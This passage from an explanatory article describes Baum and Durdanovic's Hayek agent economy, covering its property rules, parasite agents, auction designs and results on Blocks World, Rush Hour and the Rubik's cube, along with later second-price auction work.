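The first buyer in each puzzle has no previous owner to pay, so its payment leaves the system. An owner can keep ownership by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

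Suppose agent A improves a state, agent U changes nothing, and agent C finishes the puzzle for a reward of 100. Each pays rent of 1 for the computer time it uses.

| Agent | Pays for the world | Receives | Rent | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 1 | 39 |
| U | 60 | 60 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 60 | 100 | 1 | 39 |

U would break even if it paid no rent, but rent makes it lose 1 each time. It actually loses more than that, because C can already use the state that U bids for. U has to bid more than C's 60 to win the auction, and C will still pay only 60 afterwards.

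The three profits add up to 77, which is the reward of 100 minus the opening price of 20 and the rent of 3, because the prices in between cancel out. An agent that profits without improving the overall result therefore does so at another agent's expense, and an agent that keeps making bad purchases runs out of money.

Single ownership also blocks the other methods parasites used in Holland's systems. F took half of B's income by posting a message alongside B, but in Hayek two agents cannot sell the same world at the same time. G took a share of the reward by being active when it arrived, but the owner in Hayek receives the whole reward.

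Money is also conserved when agents are created. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself, funds the copy from its own wealth and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. The program deletes an agent whose wealth drops below the starting sum and returns what is left to its creator. Because a new agent starts exactly at that limit and pays for every instruction it runs, it has to make a profit on its first puzzle to survive, according to the published pseudocode.

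### Baum's diagnosis of Holland's scheme

Baum and Durdanovic traced the trouble with classifier systems to shared rewards, which have no clear owner and so produce a "tragedy of the commons". The phrase comes from the example of a shared pasture, which each herder overuses because most of the harm falls on the others.

Suppose two useful rules share a reward of 100, so each gets 50. A third rule becomes active and interferes with their work, reducing the reward to 90. Each rule now gets 30, so the third rule gains even though it reduces the total. Baum and Durdanovic describe EURISKO as another system that did not enforce property rights.

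Their account also explains how a useful rule can go broke. In a stable chain, each agent must on average sell for more than it paid, so bids have to rise towards the reward. But human programmers tend to use high bids to give urgent rules priority. If a programmer sets a braking rule's bid at 90 to make sure it acts, and the ordinary steering rule that follows bids 40, the braking rule loses 50 each time. Baum pointed out that many working programs that a person could write in such a language would therefore not survive in the economy.

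### Blocks, cubes and parked cars

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks, one of which is a fixed pattern. The program has to copy the pattern onto another stack by moving one block at a time among the other three, and then declare that it has finished. It receives a reward only if the copy is correct, and the reward equals the height of the pattern.

The first version of Hayek had needed more help. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reported that it could solve problems of any size when given intermediate rewards and simple features of the puzzle. The second version, described in *Toward Code Evolution By Artificial Economies* (Baum and Durdanovic, 1998), had rent, inherited wealth and intellectual property. Its agents used a low-level programming language that proved ineffective, and people could not understand the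 results.

The third version used Lisp-like expressions and received a reward only at the end. In some runs, the experimenters also supplied a function that counted how many blocks, from the bottom up, were already correct. The table gives the pattern heights that Baum and Durdanovic reported for Hayek and the methods they compared it with.

| Method | Counting function supplied? | Result |
|---|---|---|
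| Hayek | Yes | Nearly 90% of 200-block patterns in the best run |
| Hayek | No | About 50 blocks |
| Hayek with a random-choice instruction | No | 20 blocks consistently after a week |
| Neural network | Yes | About 8 blocks |
| Neural network | No | 4 blocks |
| Genetic programming | Tried with various instruction sets | 70% of 3-block and 30% of 4-block patterns |

The neural network had an easier task because the experimenters told it when the copy was complete. The random-choice instruction helped Hayek discover the exact counting function, but running the discovered version made learning perhaps a hundred times slower.

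The successful economies contained a thousand or more agents. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, and hundreds of "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct ones. Most bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the stacker that would make the most progress usually won. "Closers" declared the puzzle finished. On large puzzles, hundreds of agents acted in turn before any reward arrived, whereas classifier systems rarely kept a stable chain of more than a few rules.

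These comparisons do not isolate the effect of ownership. Hayek's agents also learned sequences of moves, while the neural network had to judge the state after each move. Genetic programming used the same language as Hayek, so the language alone cannot explain the gap, but genetic programming searched for one complete program instead of many small ones.

Hayek learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and then stopped improving. In Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free a marked one, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles over several runs, nine of them in the best single run. Genetic programming solved none of the puzzles in full.

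### Runs with the rules broken

Better evidence about property rules comes from runs in which Baum and Durdanovic changed one of them. More than once, when new agents arrived with money from outside the economy or a bug in the code created money, the agents soon exploited it and stopped cooperating to solve puzzles. This is the closest that Hayek came to H59, because agents grew rich from a fault in the accounts instead of from useful work.

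Money could also leave the economy too quickly. The charge for computer time had to stay below a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, because above that the economy collapsed into more or less random agents.

In another set of runs, the program chose each auction's winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as Wilson had done in ZCS. In these runs it never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on the cube. Baum and Durdanovic saw choosing winners at random as a violation of property rights, since an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world by outbidding others.

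A simpler explanation is that a long solution needs an adequate agent at every step, and random choice sometimes picks a bad one. If each choice were adequate 95 per cent of the time, a sequence of ten would succeed in 60 per cent of attempts and a sequence of a hundred in 0.6 per cent. The economy could fail on large puzzles for this reason even if no useless agent ever made a profit. The runs with created money support the theory more strongly, because in those runs the experimenters saw agents exploiting the fault.

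Baum and Durdanovic's results show that the economy as a whole did useful work, but not how many of its thousand agents were needed. They did not report deleting rich agents one at a time to see whether performance fell.

### Memory and second-price auctions

In Blocks World, the agents can observe everything they need to know. In 2001, Ivo Kwee, Marcus Hutter and Schmidhuber reimplemented a market of this kind and tested it on a toy problem where the agents could not, so the system had to remember earlier events. Memory makes pricing harder because an agent that records a useful fact may earn nothing for it until much later, so it depends on the next buyer to recognise what the record is worth.

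In Hayek, the winner pays what it bid, so an agent gains by bidding less than it thinks the world is worth, provided it still wins. In 2020, Michael Chang and colleagues instead used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent that bids low can then lose the auction but cannot lower the price it pays. Chang's team proved that the best behaviour for the whole system is also an equilibrium, meaning no agent could gain by changing only its own bids. The proof does not guarantee that agents learning by trial and error will reach that equilibrium.

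Second-price auctions conflict with conservation of money. Suppose the two highest bids are 80 and 50. If the buyer pays 50 and the program credits the seller with 80, the program has created 30. If the seller gets only 50, it receives too little for a state worth 80. Chang's team gave each agent a duplicate so that the two highest bids would be almost equal. By the removal test, each duplicate would look useless, although the pair keeps the second price close to the highest bid.

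### Buyers that pay too much

The argument for Hayek assumes that agents make only profitable purchases. Agents that start as random code also make unprofitable ones, and Baum and Durdanovic expected other agents to exploit them until they went broke. Even a trained agent can misjudge a purchase. For one Rush Hour puzzle, Baum and Durdanovic print a solution with the bids and the final reward of 13, which are enough to calculate the agents' gains before rent and payments to creators.

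| Agent | Paid | Received | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 | −0.741 |

The last agent acted twice, and its second payment, of 13.853, went to itself. It overpaid A1006 by at least 0.741 but survived because it made money on other puzzles. All four agents may have been useful here, but the same mistake could support a useless agent. Miller and Drexler wrote that a productive entity may unwittingly support an unproductive process, and they expected competition to correct this. For example, a rival that avoided the bad purchases could bid more for the good ones, leaving the overpaying agent with only its losses. This correction can't happen until mutation produces such a rival.

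Suppose U buys the world for 60, changes nothing and sells it for 70 to an agent that can resell it for only 60. If that buyer has 100 to spare, it can make this mistake ten times, and U earns 90 after rent. U's income then stops unless another agent overpays. Hayek constantly creates new agents, and Baum and Durdanovic noted that they often made the system fail. Their creators have to fund them, which limits how much any agent can earn from their mistakes. If each new agent instead brought 100 of new money into the system, U could profit from them indefinitely.

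A seller might also produce states that look better than they are. Most bids in Blocks World depended on the number of correct blocks, and hardly at all on how deeply the next block needed was buried. An agent could add one correct block while piling ten others on top of the next one needed, and still sell the resulting state at a higher price. Hayek got stuck on puzzles with deeply buried blocks, but Baum and Durdanovic did not say whether any agent profited by burying them.

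### Too few buyers, and the wrong reward

Competition between buyers makes a seller's price fair. Suppose A pays 20 for the world and prepares it for C, the only agent that can collect the reward of 100. If the next-highest bidder offers 10, C can win with a bid of 11, and A loses 9 although its work was essential. A could lose money in the same way if there were two capable buyers and both kept their bids low. Neither case creates money, but C takes credit that belongs to A and may drive A out of the system. Miller and Drexler expected fraud and monopoly to remain possible in computational markets. Neither they nor Baum and Durdanovic reported collusion between agents.

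Accurate accounting also cannot correct a reward for the wrong thing. Suppose a designer pays 1 for every correct block placed in Blocks World and charges nothing for removing one. An agent could buy the world for 60, lift the top correct block, put it back and resell the world for 60. It would collect 1 from the designer each time and profit as long as its rent was less than 1. Deleting the agent would not reduce the number of puzzles solved. Charging 1 for each correct block removed would close this loophole.

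Baum's first version of Hayek used intermediate rewards, but there is no report of an agent exploiting them in this way. In some of the Rubik's cube runs, the reward was the number of coloured squares in the right place, out of 54. The agents earned money by putting more squares in the right place, but they did not solve the cube. Hayek learned to add about 20 correct squares, then reached positions where further progress required long sequences of moves that would not undo what was already right.
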